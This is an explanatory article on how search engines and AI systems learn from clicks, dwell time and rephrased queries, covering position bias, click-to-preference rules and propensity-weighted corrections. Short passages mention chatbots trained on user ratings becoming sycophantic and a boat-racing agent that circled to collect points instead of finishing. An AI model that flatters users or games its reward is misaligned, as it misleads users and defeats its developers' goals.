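# Learning from clicks, searches and other user signals in AI systems

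## What user signals are

A user signal is a recorded user action, such as a click, a repeated search, a rating or a reply, that a software system treats as evidence about its own output. Search engines use these signals to rank pages, social networks use them to fill people's feeds, and chatbot companies use them to train their models. People produce them by the million just by using a product, so they cost less to collect than expert judgments. However, a click shows only that a person decided to click, not that they found what they needed. Much of the research on user signals concerns this difference.

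### One search, as a log records it

A search engine's servers automatically keep a running record, or log, of what users do. In *United States of America v. Google LLC* (2025), the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia gave examples of what Google collects: the link a user clicks, how long the user hovers over a link, and whether and how quickly the user clicks back (reproduced in Search Engine Roundtable's *New Court Docs*). These examples don't include the user's reason for searching, and according to *On Search Engine Evaluation Metrics* (2013), search logs in general hold no information about what the user needed to know.

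*Beyond Clicks*, a paper by Microsoft researchers (Hassan, Shi and colleagues, 2013), uses a real case to show how misleading a click can be. A user typed "greenfield, mn accident" and clicked one of the results. Thirty-six seconds later, the user typed "woman dies in a fatal accident in greenfield, minnesota" and clicked a different result.

The second query suggests that the first page didn't satisfy the user, even though they spent 36 seconds on it. Earlier work had found that people who stay on a page for more than 30 seconds tend to be satisfied with it. But this page described an accident in 2010, and the user was searching one day after a fatal accident in July 2012. No page about the 2012 accident appeared in the top twenty results for the first query. Most likely the user read for half a minute, realised it was the wrong accident, and tried again.

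Hassan and colleagues call a query successful if it met the user's information need, and they treat success as a yes or no. Craswell and Radlinski, in *Experimentation and Continuous Improvement at Bing*, explain that Microsoft's search engine could open a window after each search to ask how it went, but that this would annoy people. The engineers therefore have to infer success from behaviour, using a "surrogate measure", more commonly called a proxy, which is a measurable quantity that stands in for what they care about.

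Some proxies are much better than others. Hassan and colleagues had at least three annotators examine each of about 6,000 pairs of consecutive queries, re-enacting the search and judging whether the first query had satisfied the user. The rule "any click means success" agreed with the annotators 39% of the time, worse than a coin toss. Requiring the user to spend at least 30 seconds on a clicked result raised agreement to 56%. A rule that ignored clicks and checked only whether the next query rephrased the first reached 79%, and a model that used both clicks and the next query reached 84%. These rates don't represent web search as a whole, because the researchers had rebalanced the sample to include more of a rarer kind of case, and it contained only searches followed by a second query, roughly two thirds of the total. The annotators were also guessing at someone else's satisfaction, though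 they had more evidence than a click.

A missing click is just as hard to interpret. Someone who types "how tall is" and a celebrity's name may see the answer on the results page and leave satisfied, but the log entry looks the same as the entry for someone who gave up. Finding the answer without clicking has become more common now that search engines show AI-written summaries above the links. Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025) followed the browsing of 900 American adults for a month. They clicked an ordinary result on 8% of visits to pages with a summary and 15% of visits to pages without one. They ended their browsing session after 26% of visits to pages with a summary and 16% of visits to pages without one. Part of the difference may come from the kind of search, because long queries and questions trigger summaries more often.

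Even a long click is now an ambiguous sign of satisfaction. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) point out in *From User Behaviors to Satisfaction Judgments* that a user who spends a minute on a page below an AI summary may be there because the summary left something out, or because it made them curious. They compared behaviour with users' own satisfaction scores, given on a five-point scale, for 6,589 searches on a commercial engine. A rule based on reading time correlated with those scores at only 0.29, where 1 would be perfect agreement, and a rule based on clicks and rephrased queries at 0.18. Both rules also used a separate score for the summary's quality. A language model trained to interpret each action in the context of the query and the summary reached 0.46, which is a clear improvement but still far from perfect agreement.

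### Implicit and explicit feedback

Everything in the Greenfield log is implicit feedback, which users give without meaning to rate anything. Explicit feedback is a judgment the user means to give, such as a thumbs-up or a survey answer. According to *Mining Implicit Relevance Feedback from User Behavior for Web Question Answering* (2020), explicit feedback interrupts people and few of them give it, while implicit feedback is far more plentiful and costs less to collect but is noisy and often biased. Explicit feedback also has the advantage that it can be negative. A thumbs-down is a clear complaint, whereas a result that nobody clicked may be bad or may have gone unseen.

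Explicit feedback also depends on the form that collects it. *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI* (Frik, Bernd and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 32 AI products that ask users for feedback, including ChatGPT and Google Search, and found feedback tools that were hard to discover and unclearly worded. A vote for or against an answer also doesn't show what the voter liked or disliked about it.

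The boundary between explicit and implicit signals is blurry. *Beyond Explicit and Implicit* (2025) argues that the split describes signals from the system's side and can miss what users intend. For example, some people click on a video to get more like it in their feed, but the log records this instruction as an ordinary click.

### One user and many

A single signal is weak evidence, so operators usually work with the aggregate signal, which is the same act summed or averaged over many users. Aggregating reduces some errors but not others.

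Suppose a search engine has two pages for a query, and page B is the better answer. If both were shown in equally good positions, 40% of searchers would click B and 30% would click A. But the engine puts A on top, and the top position adds 15 percentage points to the click rate of any page shown there. This is position bias, the tendency to look at and click higher results regardless of their relevance. The logged click rates will then be about 45% for A and 40% for B, so the worse page leads by 5 points.

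Chance comes on top of this, since any one searcher may be in a hurry or hit the wrong link. The random error of an average over *n* independent users is σ/√*n*, where σ measures how much single users vary. A hundred times as many users therefore make the random error ten times smaller. For the gap between A and B, treating clicks on the two pages as independent, the figures are:

| Users | Expected lead of A in the log | Typical random error | Error from position |
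|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 points | 7 points | 15 points |
| 10,000 | 5 points | 0.7 points | 15 points |
| 1,000,000 | 5 points | 0.07 points | 15 points |

With a hundred users, the operator cannot tell which page leads, but with a million, the operator can be practically certain that A leads and will wrongly conclude that A is better. Averaging over more users doesn't remove the 15-point bias, because it is the same for every user. Removing it takes outside knowledge, for instance from showing some users the two pages in the opposite order. Joachims, Granka and colleagues checked clicks against human judgments of relevance in *Evaluating the accuracy of implicit feedback from clicks and query reformulations*, and called them "informative but biased".

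Averages also can't show what a particular user wants, even when they are accurate. Craswell and Radlinski give the example of the query "florida songs", which could mean songs about Florida or songs by the rapper Flo Rida. A million clicks can show which meaning is more common without showing which one the next person has in mind.

### Label, reward and measure

Operators use signals in three ways. The oldest is as labels, the answers attached to the examples a model learns from. *Evaluating the Robustness of Learning from Implicit Feedback* describes a search engine that treats a clicked result as probably more relevant than one the user saw earlier in the list and skipped. If a user clicks only the third result, the engine gets two labels, one saying that the third result is better than the first and one saying that it is better than the second. The same reasoning applies when a user rephrases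 a query. If the user finds a good page on the second attempt, the engine learns to prefer it to the pages the user skipped on the first. From many such pairs, the engine learns a ranking, the order in which it shows results.

A signal can also serve as a reward, the number a model is trained to maximize. Chatbot developers commonly have people compare several answers from a model and choose the best. People cannot judge every answer the model produces in training, so developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict their judgments and use its predictions as the reward. Developers can also use thumbs-up ratings from ordinary users in this process, but this risks sycophancy, where the model gives answers that please users but are inaccurate or against their interests.

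A flaw in a reward tends to do more damage than a flaw in a label, because training searches for the highest-scoring outputs, including those that score highly only because of the flaw. *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) describes a model trained to play a boat-racing game with the score as its reward. The score was a reasonable proxy for racing well until the model was trained to maximise it. The model learned to go round in circles collecting points and never finished the race.

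The remaining use of user signals is to measure how well a product works. In an A/B test, an operator assigns users at random to two groups, shows each group a different version of the product, and compares what they do. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average, so a difference in behaviour beyond what chance would produce must come from the product. Companies rely on these tests because intuition is a poor guide to which changes will work. Kohavi, Deng and colleagues (2012) report in *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* that only a third of the ideas tested at Microsoft improved the number they were meant to improve.

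Even a well-run test can measure the wrong thing. Kohavi and colleagues describe a bug in one Bing experiment that gave users very poor results. Two of the company's main metrics still improved, with queries per user rising by more than 10% and revenue per user by more than 30%. Users searched again because their first search had failed, and they clicked on ads because the ordinary results had become worse than the ads.

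Their remedy was to take the number of queries apart:

queries per month = users per month × sessions per user × queries per session

A session here is a stretch of activity that ends after 30 minutes without any. The design of the test fixes the number of users in each group, so that number can't be used to compare the groups. Queries per session should generally go down, since a good engine gets people to their answer quickly, though a fall can also mean that people are giving up. Bing therefore made sessions per user a key part of its criterion, reasoning that satisfied people come back. This is still a proxy, but worse results are much less likely to raise it than to raise queries per session.

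### Choice, stated preference and need

Economists distinguish revealed preferences, which they infer from people's choices, from stated preferences, which people report when asked. Neither is the same as what serves a person's needs.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, use the example of a party guest who finishes a bowl of potato chips. A host who goes by behaviour will refill the bowl, but the guest, if asked, might have said that a handful was plenty and that the bowl should be moved. If the guest also has high blood pressure and should avoid salt, then what the guest chose (a whole bowl) differs from both what the guest would have asked for (a handful) and what the guest needed (hardly any).

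Kleinberg and colleagues turn this into a model of a person scrolling through a feed. The person has an impulsive side and a reflective side, and only the reflective side's satisfaction counts as the person's real benefit. After each item, the reflective side still has something to gain from continuing with probability *q*. With probability *p*, the item hooks the impulsive side, and the person moves on to the next item regardless. If *p* is zero, longer sessions mean happier users, and a platform can safely aim for them. Otherwise a session may grow longer because *q* rose, which is good for the user, or because *p* rose, which is not, and session length alone does not show which happened. Kleinberg and colleagues assume throughout that the platform sincerely wants its users to be happy, so the problem does not depend on greed. The problem also applies to engagement in general, the sum of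 clicks, likes, replies, shares and time spent that many platforms try to increase.

Asking people what they want does identify the guest who wanted only a handful, but *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (2022) notes that people may misreport what they want and that the wording of a question affects the answer. People may also approve of things that do them no good. In *Association Between Antibiotic Receipt and Provider Rating Within a National Telemedicine Practice*, Kambam, Salehian and colleagues (2024) examined 47,695 video consultations for colds and bronchitis, selected so that antibiotics were never the right treatment. Patients gave the doctor or nurse five stars in 97.7% of visits that ended with an antibiotic and in 92.4% of visits that ended with no prescription at all.

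The paper expresses doubt that so small a difference is meaningful, and for a single doctor it may well not be. But ratings below five stars were about three times as common without a prescription (7.6% against 2.3%), and a system trained to maximise ratings over millions of visits could easily pick up a gap of that size. The study is observational, and the patients who got antibiotics more often had a bronchitis diagnosis, but the gap remained after adjusting for that.

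Need is the hardest of the three to identify. Gabriel discusses it as interest or well-being, which usually includes health, education, autonomy and social relationships, and acknowledges that nobody can observe it directly. He also gives a reason not to rely on either kind of preference instead: people who have had little all their lives may come to want little. A system that gave them exactly what they chose or asked for would not improve their situation.

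### The feedback loop

A system that learns from its users also affects what they do next. *Bias and Debias in Recommender System* (2020) describes a loop in which users produce data, a model learns from it, and users' reactions to the model's output become the next round of data. An item that starts near the top collects clicks because people see it, and those clicks keep it there, while a better item further down is not seen enough to overtake it. According to *Related Pins at Pinterest* (2017), engineers at the image-sharing site trained a new recommendation model on the latest data and could not beat the model already in use, apparently because the data covered only items which that model had ranked highly. They began showing a random selection to a small share of visitors. Those visitors got worse recommendations, but models trained on their clicks did better than models trained on the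 much larger biased log. People's tastes may also shift with what they see, and random samples do not solve this problem. After enough rounds, it becomes hard to tell how far the system has shaped the preferences it appears to have learned.

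## Cornell and Microsoft: what a click reveals

A search log shows that the top result gets far more clicks than the others, but not how much of this lead comes from position bias. It also doesn't distinguish results a person read and rejected from those they never saw. To find out, researchers at Cornell University tracked students' eyes while they searched Google. *Accurately Interpreting Clickthrough Data as Implicit Feedback* (Joachims, Granka and colleagues, 2005) compared the students' clicks with human judgments of relevance, and Joachims and colleagues extended the analysis in 2007.

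### Tracking where people look

In the first phase, 34 undergraduates each answered the same ten questions, starting from Google. Five questions asked for a particular page, such as the homepage of Michael Jordan, the statistician. The other five asked for a fact, such as the location of the tallest mountain in New York. Students chose their own queries and gave their answers aloud. A camera recorded their fixations, the pauses of 200 to 300 milliseconds in which people take in most of what they read. The camera produced usable recordings for 29 students.

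For the second phase, the researchers recruited 22 more students and got usable recordings from 16. This time, a server between the browser and Google altered the results page. Six of the 16 saw Google's normal order, five saw the top two results swapped, and five saw the whole list in reverse. None of the students reported suspecting anything when asked afterwards.

Five judges then ordered the results of every search by how promising their summaries looked for answering the question. They saw the summaries in random order, so Google's ranking couldn't influence them. When two judges each had a preference between two summaries, they agreed 89.5% of the time in the first phase and 82.5% in the second. For the second phase, judges also ordered the web pages themselves, and agreed 86.4% of the time. These figures are a rough upper limit on how often clicks could match the judges' preferences,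 since even people trying to judge relevance don't always agree.

Students mostly read from top to bottom. They looked at the first two summaries almost equally often and at later ones less, with another drop around the sixth or seventh result, where most students had to scroll. Before clicking the third result, they had looked at the second in 83% of cases and at the first in 74%. They looked at the result just below the one they clicked only about half the time. Students therefore probably saw and passed over the unclicked results above a click, but they may not have seen those further down.

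Relevance did affect clicks. When the list was reversed, the average position of a clicked result moved from 2.66 to 4.03, because students went further down to find the better results. They also clicked less, 0.64 times per query instead of 0.80.

### Two biases in clicking

Students looked at the first two results about equally often but clicked the first much more. To see whether position was responsible, the researchers counted the searches in which a student clicked only one of the two:

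| Order shown | Result the judges preferred | Clicked only the first | Clicked only the second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | First | 19 | 1 |
| Normal | Second | 5 | 2 |
| Swapped | First | 15 | 1 |
| Swapped | Second | 10 | 7 |

The better result won almost every time when it came first but less than half the time when it came second. If position made no difference, it would have won equally often in either place. The differences are statistically significant, but the counts are small and come from a handful of students, so they are better evidence that the bias exists than of how large it is.

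Joachims and colleagues call this "trust bias", on the theory that people trust Google to put the best result first. In 2007 they called this theory a conjecture, and their data suggest a simpler explanation for some of the clicks. In the first phase, students who clicked the first result had looked at the second before clicking only 57% of the time. The eye tracker missed some looks, but many of these students probably never compared the two results.

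Later studies suggest that position affects where people look more reliably than what they choose. Schultheiß, Sünkler and Lewandowski, in *We still trust in Google, but less than 10 years ago*, repeated a similar 2007 experiment with 25 participants. Position still influenced where people looked more than relevance did, but relevance now determined what they clicked. Allawati, McKay and colleagues (2026), in *An Eye Tracking Study*, tested results pages with AI-generated answers above the links. People still looked most at the top left of the page and went through the links much as they had in older studies, although they engaged more with the AI content.

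The other bias comes from the surrounding results. Joachims and colleagues averaged the judges' rankings of the results students clicked, with 1 being the best result on the page. The average was 2.10 with the normal order and 2.45 with the reversed order. When the results near the top are worse, people settle for something worse. They might therefore click a result in a poor list that they would skip in a good one, so it is risky to count a click as a vote for that result.

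### From clicks to preferences

The Cornell researchers addressed this by treating a click only as a preference for that result over the higher-ranked ones the user skipped. Suppose a search returns five results, and the user clicks the second, comes back, and then clicks the fifth. This gives four preferences: 2 over 1, 5 over 1, 5 over 3, and 5 over 4. The method doesn't rank 2 against 5 or measure whether either is any good.

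This rule, called Click > Skip Above, avoids much of the trust bias because it records a preference only when the user passed over a higher result. It also accounts for the quality of the list, since it only compares results that appeared together. The researchers tested it alongside four variants and measured how often each rule's preferences matched those of the judges, which guessing would do 50% of the time.

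| Rule | Preferences in the example | Summaries, first phase | Summaries, second phase | Full pages, second phase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Click > Skip Above | 2>1, 5>1, 5>3, 5>4 | 80.8% | 83.1% | 78.2% |
| Last Click > Skip Above | 5>1, 5>3, 5>4 | 83.1% | 83.8% | 80.9% |
| Click > Earlier Click | 5>2 | 67.2% | 46.9% | 64.3% |
| Click > Skip Previous (the result just above) | 2>1, 5>4 | 82.3% | 81.6% | 80.7% |
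| Click > No-Click Next (the result just below) | 2>3 | 84.1% | 70.4% | 67.4% |
| Agreement between judges | | 89.5% | 82.5% | 86.4% |

Click > Skip Above agreed with the judges almost as often as they agreed with each other, and it still scored 83.0% when the list was reversed. Treating results clicked later as better than those clicked earlier worked badly. Click > No-Click Next had the best score in the first phase, but that score is misleading because the rule's preferences always agree with Google's order. Someone who blindly clicked the first result every time would score 62.4% under this rule. With the list reversed, the rule scored 70.0%.

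Most of the rules agreed slightly less with judgments of the full pages than with judgments of the summaries. People decide what to click based on the summary, and a page can be worse than its summary suggests.

Every preference that Click > Skip Above produces contradicts the order on the screen. Dou, Song and colleagues (2008) point out in *Are Click-through Data Adequate for Learning Web Search Rankings?* that a system could satisfy all of these preferences by reversing the list. To avoid this, Radlinski and Joachims (2006), in *Minimally Invasive Randomization for Collecting Unbiased Preferences from Clickthrough Logs*, proposed small changes to the order of results that make the preferences independent of position, under reasonable assumptions. Dou and colleagues object that this can make results worse for users, especially when it swaps the top two. Another approach, which Baidu has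 used, is to leave the order alone and correct for position statistically.

Dou and colleagues added up 46 days of clicks and assumed that whichever of two pages got more clicks for a query was the better one, without correcting for position. Among clicked pages, these preferences agreed only weakly with human judges, with a correlation of about 0.20 on a scale where 0 means no association and 1 means perfect agreement. Yet a ranking system trained on the clicks could do better than one trained on the judges' ratings. Dou and colleagues suggest that judges sometimes fail to guess what searchers want, and that a five-grade scale hides small differences between pages. Agreement with the judges rose to about 0.7 for pairs of pages whose click counts differed by more than 500, but those pairs alone were not enough to train a good ranking.

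### Query chains

Comparing results within one list helps little when the list contains nothing useful. People often then try another query. Radlinski and Joachims (2005), in *Query Chains*, used these follow-up queries to learn about the first one. A query chain is a series of queries from one person looking for the same thing.

For example, someone searches for "oed", clicks nothing, then searches for "oxford english dictionary" and clicks a result. People usually look at the top two results, so the system assumes that this person saw the top two for "oed" and rejected both. It records the page they eventually clicked as a better result for "oed" than either of those. The search engine can learn this even if the page doesn't contain the letters "oed".

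These preferences matched the judges' view of the full pages 84.5% of the time, close to the 86.4% agreement between judges. When the earlier query did get a click, preferences for the later page over results skipped earlier were only 68.0% accurate. If someone leaves a results page without clicking and then finds something with a new query, that is strong evidence that the first results were poor. Google has also used rephrased queries in its ranking.

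Radlinski and Joachims tested the idea on the search engine of Cornell's library, which covered about 13,500 web pages. They treated queries from the same internet address within half an hour as one chain. In a hand-checked sample, this rule was right for 91.6% of the query pairs it linked. Between June and December 2004 they collected 9,949 queries and 7,429 clicks. These produced 120,134 preferences, compared with 45,610 when the researchers ignored the chains.

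Their system scores a document *d* for a query *q* as

score(*d*, *q*) = *w* · Φ(*d*, *q*)

Here Φ is a long list of yes-or-no facts about the document and the query, and *w* gives each fact a weight. The score is the sum of the weights of the facts that are true. Some facts concern where the old search engine ranked the document, such as whether it was in the top five. Others link a word to a document, such as "the query contains 'oed' and this is the dictionaries page". A preference for document A over document B then becomes a condition on the weights:

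*w* · Φ(A, *q*) ≥ *w* · Φ(B, *q*) + 1 − ξ

A should score at least one point higher than B, and ξ is the amount by which it falls short. Training finds the weights that minimise ½*w*·*w* + *C*Σξ. The first term penalises large weights, so a few stray clicks can't easily produce a big change. The second penalises unmet preferences, and the constant *C* sets the balance between the two.

The researchers also had to stop the system from simply reversing the list. They gave each of the 28 facts about the old ranking a weight of at least 1. All 28 are true of the document that used to come first, so it starts with at least 28 points, while a document outside the old top 100 starts with none. The lower document can still reach the top, but only if the word weights favour it by enough to close the gap, which takes a good deal of evidence from users.

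From December 2004 to February 2005, library users saw lists that mixed results from two rankings, with equally many from each on average. The new ranking's results got more clicks on 32% of queries and the old ranking's on 20%, with no difference on the rest. Compared with a version trained without query chains, the new ranking got more clicks on 17% of queries and fewer on 13%. Both differences are statistically significant. Mixing the results removes the advantage of position, but the researchers still measured success by clicks, so a result with a misleadingly attractive summary could count as an improvement.

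The learned weights show where the gains came from. A search for "lexus" used to return nothing. The system learned to put the Lexis-Nexis database first, because users had misspelled the name and then corrected themselves. It also learned a pointless link between the word "and" and a library newsletter. For "ndlf", it learned to push down old meeting notes that people looking for the National Digital Library Foundation kept rejecting. But the search engine had never indexed the foundation's main page, so users still couldn't find it, and the system couldn't learn from their clicks to show it.

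Real users don't behave consistently, so the researchers also checked how much error the method could tolerate. *Evaluating the Robustness of Learning from Implicit Feedback* describes a simulation in which 4,000 artificial users searched and clicked with varying accuracy. At the four noise levels, 5%, 11%, 18% and 48% of the preferences were wrong. The ranking improved at every level, though by less as the errors increased. The researchers estimated from disagreements between human judges that a judge is wrong 7% to 14% of the time, so the lower noise levels are more realistic.

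### Reading time and satisfaction

The Cornell rules use only clicks and queries. Microsoft researchers also looked at what people do after a click, including how long they stay on the page (dwell time). In *Evaluating Implicit Measures to Improve Web Search* (2005), Fox, Karnawat and colleagues tested whether this behaviour correlates with the satisfaction users report. According to a summary by Joachims and colleagues, a combination of signals, including reading time and how the user left the page, predicted the relevance of a single result well. The length of a search session and the number of results pages in it indicated the user's satisfaction with the whole session.

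Reading time is less dependable when used alone. Joachims and colleagues cite a 2004 study in which Kelly and Belkin found that reading time didn't indicate relevance in search because it varied too much between people and tasks. A phone number takes a few seconds to read, but someone may spend several minutes on a long article before realising that it doesn't answer their question.

Despite this, the 30-second rule for satisfied clicks became popular. *Modeling Dwell Time to Predict Click-level Satisfaction* (Kim, Awadallah and colleagues, 2014) replaced the single cut-off with estimates, for each kind of click, of how long satisfied and dissatisfied visits typically last. A model using these estimates predicted satisfaction significantly better than earlier methods based on dwell time.

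### Twelve million interactions

*Improving Web Search Ranking by Incorporating User Behavior Information* (Agichtein, Brill and Dumais, 2006) tested whether user behaviour could improve a commercial search engine that was already heavily tuned. It used 3,000 random queries from the engine's logs. Human judges had rated about 30 results for each query on a six-point scale from "Perfect" to "Bad". The behaviour data covered more than 12 million interactions over eight weeks and came from members of the public who had agreed to share it. Their behaviour is harder to interpret than that of students answering set questions in a laboratory.

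The researchers averaged behaviour over all searches for the same query, rather than relying on any one user's clicks, and compared it with what was normal. One measure was the difference between a result's clicks and the number expected for its position, so a result in fifth place could look promising if it got more clicks than fifth results usually do. This adjustment mattered because position bias was strong in the public data too. When the first relevant result was in fifth place, the irrelevant results above it got more clicks than it did. Other measures included dwell time and how many words the query shared with the result's title and with the user's next query.

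One way to use this information is to reorder an existing list. The researchers gave each result a rank *I* based on behaviour, combined it with the original rank *O*, and sorted the results by

3/(*I* + 1) + 1/(*O* + 1)

A result that was originally fifth but first on behaviour scores 3/2 + 1/6, or about 1.67. One that was originally first but third on behaviour scores 3/4 + 1/2, or 1.25, so it now ranks lower. A result with no behaviour data gets only the second term, which is based on its original rank. The other method, which worked better, is to feed the behaviour measures directly into the ranking model along with its other inputs.

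The researchers added behaviour data to two systems. The simpler one used the text of pages and the links between them. The other, the full ranker, was a neural network that used hundreds of measures and had been tuned on human ratings. The table shows how often the first result was relevant, meaning judges had rated it "Good" or better.

| System | All test queries | Queries with behaviour data |
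|---|---|---|
| Text and links | 50.3% | 52.5% |
| Text and links, plus behaviour | 62.0% | 68.7% |
| Full ranker | 59.7% | 63.2% |
| Full ranker, plus behaviour | 62.9% | 69.3% |

With behaviour data, the simple system outperformed the full ranker, so this data was at least as useful as hundreds of other measures. Reordering the simple system's results by clicks alone raised its score from 50.3% to 57.7%, and using all the behaviour measures raised it to 60.5%.

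The paper's headline improvement of up to 31% is the relative gain of the simple system on queries with behaviour data. The full ranker's gains, 10% on those queries and about 5% on all test queries, are a better guide to what a search company could expect.

The two figures differ because of the queries with no recorded clicks, which made up more than half of the test queries. More than half of the queries people send to search engines are unique, so the method has no data to learn from for these. It has very little for other long-tail queries, which very few people search for.

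Among the queries with behaviour data, those with the worst original rankings improved the most. Results for queries that the simple system already handled well got worse on average when the researchers added the data. Agichtein and colleagues suggest that many of these queries were searches for a particular website that already ranked first. Clicks on lower results may have come from a minority who wanted something else, and ranking by those clicks could make the results worse for everyone who wanted that site.

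## Baidu: correcting clicks for position

Agichtein and colleagues allowed for position bias by comparing a result's clicks with the usual number for its position. Researchers later developed a more exact correction, which provably gives the right answer on average if its assumptions hold. They tested it mainly on simulated clicks until 2022, when data from more than a billion real searches on Baidu, a Chinese search engine, became available. On this data, the correction helped much less than the simulations had suggested.

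### Dividing by the chance of being seen

The correction assumes that a click requires two things: the user examines the position, and the result there attracts a click once seen. The chance of a click is then

P(click) = *p* × *r*

Here *p* is the chance that a user examines the position, and *r* is the chance that a user who has seen the result clicks it. The model assumes that *p* depends only on the position, and *r* only on the query and the result.

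A log reveals only the product of the two. But an operator who knows *p* can count each click as 1/*p* clicks. Each showing of the result then adds 1/*p* with probability *p* × *r*, and otherwise nothing, so on average it adds

(1/*p*) × (*p* × *r*) = *r*

which is what the operator wants to know. Statisticians call an estimate that is right on average unbiased. The method, inverse propensity weighting, takes its name from the statistical term for the chance of observing something, in this case *p*. Joachims, Swaminathan and Schnabel (2016), in *Unbiased Learning-to-Rank with Biased Feedback*, applied it to position bias in search. Results without a click simply count as zero, so the operator never has to guess whether a user rejected a result or missed it. The method can't help with positions that nobody examines, since no clicks come from there.

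Suppose a search engine shows result A at rank 1, where users always look, and result B at rank 5, where one user in five looks. In 1,000 showings each, A gets 200 clicks and B gets 60. Correcting for position means counting each click on B five times, for a total of 300. B's corrected click rate is then 0.30, compared with 0.20 for A, so B is the better result and should rank higher.

This conclusion depends heavily on the examination chance. If two users in five actually looked at rank 5, B's corrected rate would be 0.15, and A would be better.

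The estimate also becomes noisy for positions that few people examine. Its typical random error over *n* showings is √(P(1 − P)/*n*)/*p*, where P is the chance of a click. The table shows what happens to result B, with its true rate of 0.30, at three different positions:

| Users who examine the position | Expected clicks in 1,000 showings | Weight of each click | Typical random error |
|---|---|---|---|
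| All | 300 | 1 | 0.014 |
| 1 in 5 | 60 | 5 | 0.038 |
| 1 in 50 | 6 | 50 | 0.12 |

In the last row, one accidental click raises the estimate by 0.05. The operator would need about 71,000 showings there to match the accuracy of 1,000 showings at the top.

A common remedy is clipping, which treats every examination chance below a threshold as equal to the threshold. This reduces the random error but brings back some of the bias. With a threshold of 0.1, each click in the last row would count 10 times instead of 50. The random error would fall to about 0.02, but the estimate would average 0.06, far below the true 0.30.

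### Training with weighted clicks

The same weights can be used in training. Joachims and colleagues trained a ranking model much as the Cornell library system did, but multiplied the penalties for unmet preferences by 1/*p*, so that clicks at rarely examined positions had more influence. They also compared the clicked result with every other candidate, including those below it, so some preferences now agreed with the order on the screen. The weights depend only on position, so the system can learn from a query that occurs just once, which matters for long-tail queries.

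In simulations, the corrected system approached the quality of one trained on complete human ratings as it received more clicks, while a system trained on uncorrected clicks barely improved. With few clicks, however, the uncorrected system did better because the correction weights added so much noise. Some clicks on irrelevant results did no lasting harm, as long as users made such mistakes equally often at every position they examined.

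The researchers then tried the method on a live search engine for scientific articles, using 21 days of clicks. In mixed lists like those in the Cornell library test, the corrected ranking beat the uncorrected one on 95 queries, lost on 60 and tied on 102. It also beat the engine's hand-tuned ranking, by 87 to 48. Both wins are clear, but the training set was small (about 7,200 clicks), and the researchers again measured success by clicks.

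### Measuring the examination chance

The most direct way to estimate *p* is to swap results at random. For some searches, the engine exchanges the first result with, say, the fifth. The original first result is equally relevant in both places, so under the model it can lose clicks only because users are less likely to examine rank 5. If 30% of users click it at rank 1 and 6% at rank 5, then users examine rank 5 one fifth as often as rank 1. Only these ratios matter, because multiplying every *p* by the same number doesn't change the order of the results.

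Swapping makes results worse for the users in the experiment. *Estimating Position Bias without Intrusive Interventions* (Agarwal, Zaitsev and colleagues, 2018) describes a way to avoid this by using differences between rankings that a company already runs. Companies often run several versions of their ranking at once, and two versions may put the same page at different ranks for the same query. If the company assigns searches to versions at random, the effect is the same as a swap. The method doesn't work if the versions get different kinds of queries.

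They tested this on the search engine of arXiv, an online archive of scientific papers. Half of about 53,000 queries went to a swap experiment and half to three ordinary rankings. The two methods gave similar estimates of the chance that people examined each position, and the estimates from ordinary rankings were more precise. The method also worked on Google Drive, where the two rankings being compared showed the same top five results for 75% of queries. Raw click rates gave badly wrong estimates of how often people examined each position.

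Researchers outside the search companies can run swaps too. For *An engine not a camera*, Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024) built a browser extension that randomly rearranged results before the user saw the page. They wanted to measure how much Google can redirect traffic by reordering its results, a question central to a European antitrust case in which Google was fined €2.42 billion for favouring its own shopping service. Eighty-five people used the extension for their everyday searches between September 2023 and January 2024, producing 45,625 usable clicks, almost all on Google.

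In the normal order, Google's top result got 43% of clicks. Its share fell to 24% when the extension moved it down one place, and to about 16% when it moved it down two. Whichever result came first got the most clicks on average. Relevance still mattered, since Google's first choice got more clicks in the top position than the second or third result did when moved there. The participants weren't a representative sample because the researchers recruited them personally, but the European Commission had reported a similar effect in Britain for a move of two places.

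Under the position model, these figures would mean that users examine the second position only about 56% as often as the first (24 divided by 43). But the Cornell eye-tracking study found that people look at the first two results almost equally often, so a swap probably measures more than how often users look at each position. Some users may trust the first result more, and others may find what they need in the result now ranked first. The correction still works if these effects multiply every result's clicks by the same factor, which is not guaranteed.

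Position is also only one part of how a page looks. For searches where Google showed a shopping box, Mendler-Dünner and colleagues estimated that the combination of adding ads and boxes and moving the top result down one place reduced that result's clicks by 66%. *Addressing Personalized Bias for Unbiased Learning to Rank* (2025) points out that people also search for different things and use different devices, so a single estimate, for each position, of the chance that someone looks at a result may not suit everyone.

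### The test on Baidu's traffic

The Baidu-ULTR dataset, named after "unbiased learning to rank", contains more than 1.2 billion search sessions from April 2022, sampled at random from Baidu's traffic. It records which results users saw, where those results appeared and which ones users clicked. According to *Whole Page Unbiased Learning to Rank* (2022), it also includes details that most such datasets lack, such as whether a result was a video or an advertisement and how much of the screen it took up. For a separate set of 7,008 queries, experts graded nearly 400,000 pairs of queries and pages from 0 to 4. Researchers can therefore train a system on clicks alone and test it against expert judgment.

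The dataset's creators tried four correction methods and found that, overall, none did significantly better than ignoring position. *Unbiased Learning to Rank Meets Reality* (Hager, Deffayet and colleagues, 2024) gives reasons to doubt this result. A random ordering of the test pages scored higher than every system in the original comparison. For one method, the chances that a user examines each position came from a software library, not Baidu's data. About a fifth of the documents were placeholders with no useful content. Teams in later competitions got much better scores but didn't test whether correcting for position was responsible.

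Hager and colleagues removed the placeholders and trained new systems on about 1.8 million sessions. They estimated position bias in four ways, and all four showed a strong advantage for the top results. They compared each correction with an uncorrected system that had the same inputs and training objective, and repeated every comparison five times. One objective scored each result separately, another scored it against the rest of the list, and a third, LambdaRank, compared pairs of results and gave more weight to the pairs that mattered most for the ranking.

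The table shows some results for systems that used a language model's representation of the query and page. The expert score adds up the grades of the top ten results, giving less weight to lower positions. The two-tower model learns separate scores for position and relevance and adds them together. The dual learning algorithm learns how likely users are to examine a result and how relevant the result is at the same time.

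| Training objective | Correction | Error in predicting clicks (lower is better) | Expert score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each result separately | None | 0.221 | 7.55 |
| Each result separately | Inverse propensity weighting | 0.214 | 7.44 |
| Each result separately | Two-tower model | 0.213 | 7.64 |
| Whole list | None | – | 7.84 |
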